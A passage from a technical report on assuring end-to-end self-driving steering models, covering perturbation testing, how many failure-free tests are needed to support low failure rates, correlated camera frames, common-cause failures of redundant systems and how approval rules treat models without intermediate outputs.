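A safety case for a steering model would need a similar chain linking each hazard to a monitor. If the hazard is leaving the lane in fog, the requirement might be that the car stays within 0.5 metres of the lane centre whenever visibility is at least 100 metres. To test this, the tester would first have to match the tool's fog settings to measurements of real fog.

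| Test | Evidence it can supply | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Search on recorded images | Possible triggering conditions | Whether the errors move the car out of its lane |
| Check of every setting in a range (VeriVis) | Limits on the steering change for the tested images | Other images, and the car's path |
| Driving in a simulator | Whether errors make the car leave its lane | Whether a real car would do the same |
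| Driving a real car | Behaviour with real cameras and steering | Other roads and rare failures |
| Test of a runtime monitor | Missed failures and false alarms | Whether the car or driver can react in time |
| Monitoring cars in service | How often conditions and failures occur | Events that the car doesn't record |

Perturbation tests are most useful for finding triggering conditions and for checking a requirement over a stated range. If a steering model fails in synthetic glare, for example, engineers can add glare to the list of known hazards, test its effect on a real car, then decide whether to retrain the model, add a sensor or exclude low sun from the operational design domain.

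The tests don't show how often a condition occurs, and the overall failure rate depends on that:

failure rate = Σ (share of drives with condition i) × (failure rate in condition i)

If a model fails on 10% of drives in low sun, and 1% of all drives take place in low sun, this causes one failure per 1,000 drives. If only 0.01% of drives take place in low sun, it causes one per 100,000. A perturbation test can at best estimate the 10% failure rate, and only if the synthetic sun has the same effect as real sun. The share of drives in low sun has to come from weather records or data from cars on the road.

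The sum also covers only the conditions on the tester's list, and no number of tests with those conditions can show that the list is complete. PerturbationDrive's list comes from earlier papers, so a hazard that no researcher had thought of would be missing. UL 4600's lists of points to consider are also explicitly not exhaustive, and design teams have to add their own. Monitoring cars in service is important partly because it can reveal triggering conditions that nobody listed.

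### Three million tests without a failure

Even if the tests represent real driving well, it takes a great many of them to show that failures are rare. If a system fails in a share p of all cases, the probability that it passes n independent tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To support a claim that the failure rate is below p at 95% confidence, that probability has to be at most 5%. Solving for n gives

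n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

To show that a model's failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million independent tests without a failure. If one test fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million. If each test is a one-minute drive, 3 million tests take 50,000 hours, or almost six years of nonstop driving. Retraining the model generally restarts the count, because the new version may fail in places where the old one didn't.

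By the same formula, the fine-tuned Passat's 12 successful runs in difficult conditions support only the conclusion that its failure rate is below 22%. DAVE-2's 10 miles on the Garden State Parkway without an intervention would be consistent with needing an intervention as often as every 3.3 miles.

A simulator can run millions of drives, but the result applies only to the simulated car. If the simulated glare is too weak, running more drives makes the result more precise without correcting the error.

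Knowing how often a condition occurs can greatly reduce the number of test drives needed. If low sun affects 1% of drives and the tester wants it to cause fewer than one failure per million drives overall, the failure rate in low sun must stay below one in 10,000. Showing this takes about 30,000 failure-free drives in low sun, instead of 3 million in all conditions. Perturbation tools could create many such drives, if the tester can show that the synthetic sun is realistic.

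### Why video frames don't count as separate tests

Neighbouring frames from a car's camera show almost the same road in the same light. A model that handles one of them will probably handle the next, so the second frame adds very little evidence. A camera that takes 30 images per second produces 3 million images in 28 hours. Driving that long without a steering error would support a rate below one error per million images if each image were an independent test, but it is too little evidence when the images are so similar.

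Statisticians have a standard correction for groups of similar measurements. For n images in clips of m images each, the effective number of independent tests is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the results for two images from the same clip. It ranges from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.5, a clip of 1,000 images counts as about two independent tests.

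SMIRK's monitor left no false positives on 1,000 images of cubes and pyramids, which would support a false-positive rate below 0.3% if the images were independent. But the images come from 40 simulated scenes, and 40 independent tests without a failure would support only a rate below 7.2%. Even that limit is optimistic, because the scenes contain just two shapes, which cross the road from two sides at ten distances.

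Borg and colleagues kept all frames from a video together when they split their development data. This avoids putting near-identical images in different subsets, a problem that weakened DeepTest's retraining experiment.

Separate drives can also be related, because drives on the same street share its bends and houses, and cars with the same software have the same faults. A tester should count the different roads, days and weather conditions as well as the drives.

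### Can anyone assure a model without intermediate outputs?

Engineers disagree about whether these methods can work for end-to-end models. A tester can check SMIRK's intermediate output to see whether the detector marked the pedestrian in the right place. DAVE-2 has no such output, so if it steers wrongly, the tester can't easily tell whether it failed to find the edge of the road or found it and chose the wrong angle.

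This affects AMLAS from its first stage, in which engineers decide which safety requirements the machine-learning component has to meet. A component that does almost all of the driving has to meet almost all of the requirements, so the engineers can't divide the problem into smaller parts and test each one separately.

Separate parts can also check one another. Suppose two systems can each keep the car safe, and each fails once in 1,000 cases. If their failures are unrelated, both fail together only once in a million cases. Supporting each system's rate takes about 3,000 failure-free tests, while supporting a one-in-a-million rate for a single system takes about 3 million.

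That calculation assumes that the two systems' failures are unrelated. Suppose both systems fail only in fog, which affects 1% of cases, and each then fails 5% of the time. Each system has an overall failure rate of one in 2,000, so multiplying the two rates suggests a joint failure once in 4 million cases. The true rate is one in 40,000, because both systems become unreliable at the same time. Two networks that use the same camera are especially likely to have this problem. A perturbation test can show whether the same fog or glare makes both fail.

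Supporters of end-to-end models argue that intermediate outputs can be misleading. NVIDIA argued in 2016 that its DAVE-2 network could optimise driving directly, rather than an intermediate step chosen by engineers, such as finding lane markings. Later tests give this argument some support. SMIRK's detector got some pedestrians' positions wrong when braking would still have been correct. On the Passat, the share of obstacles that the laser-scanner system detected was a poor predictor of whether the car would crash. Good intermediate results therefore don't prove that a car drives safely, and testers still have to check the driving, whether or not a system has intermediate outputs.

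The approval rules are partly compatible with this view. The UN rules focus on results, and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft doesn't prescribe a single performance measure. A manufacturer could in principle use an end-to-end system's driving record and simulations to argue that it is safe. The EU regulation is more demanding because it requires the system to detect relevant objects and events, respond to them and recognise when it is leaving its operational design domain. A tester can judge the response from the car's movements, but the system needs some explicit signal of fog or darkness to show that it has recognised them.

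Developers can also have an end-to-end model produce outputs that others can check. If the model outputs a planned path, as NVIDIA's Alpamayo does, a second program can test the path for collisions before the car follows it. They can train a model to list the objects it detects as well, but the list is useful evidence only if the steering depends on it. Otherwise the model could correctly list a parked car and still steer into it.

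A model like DAVE-2 would be extremely hard to assure for public roads without an independent check, though end-to-end models don't seem impossible to assure. Nearly all of the evidence would have to come from its driving, and showing a failure rate of one in a million would take millions of tests. An independent system that can detect a bad steering command and stop the car would make the task more manageable, but the manufacturer would then have to show that this system still works in the fog or glare that misleads the model.
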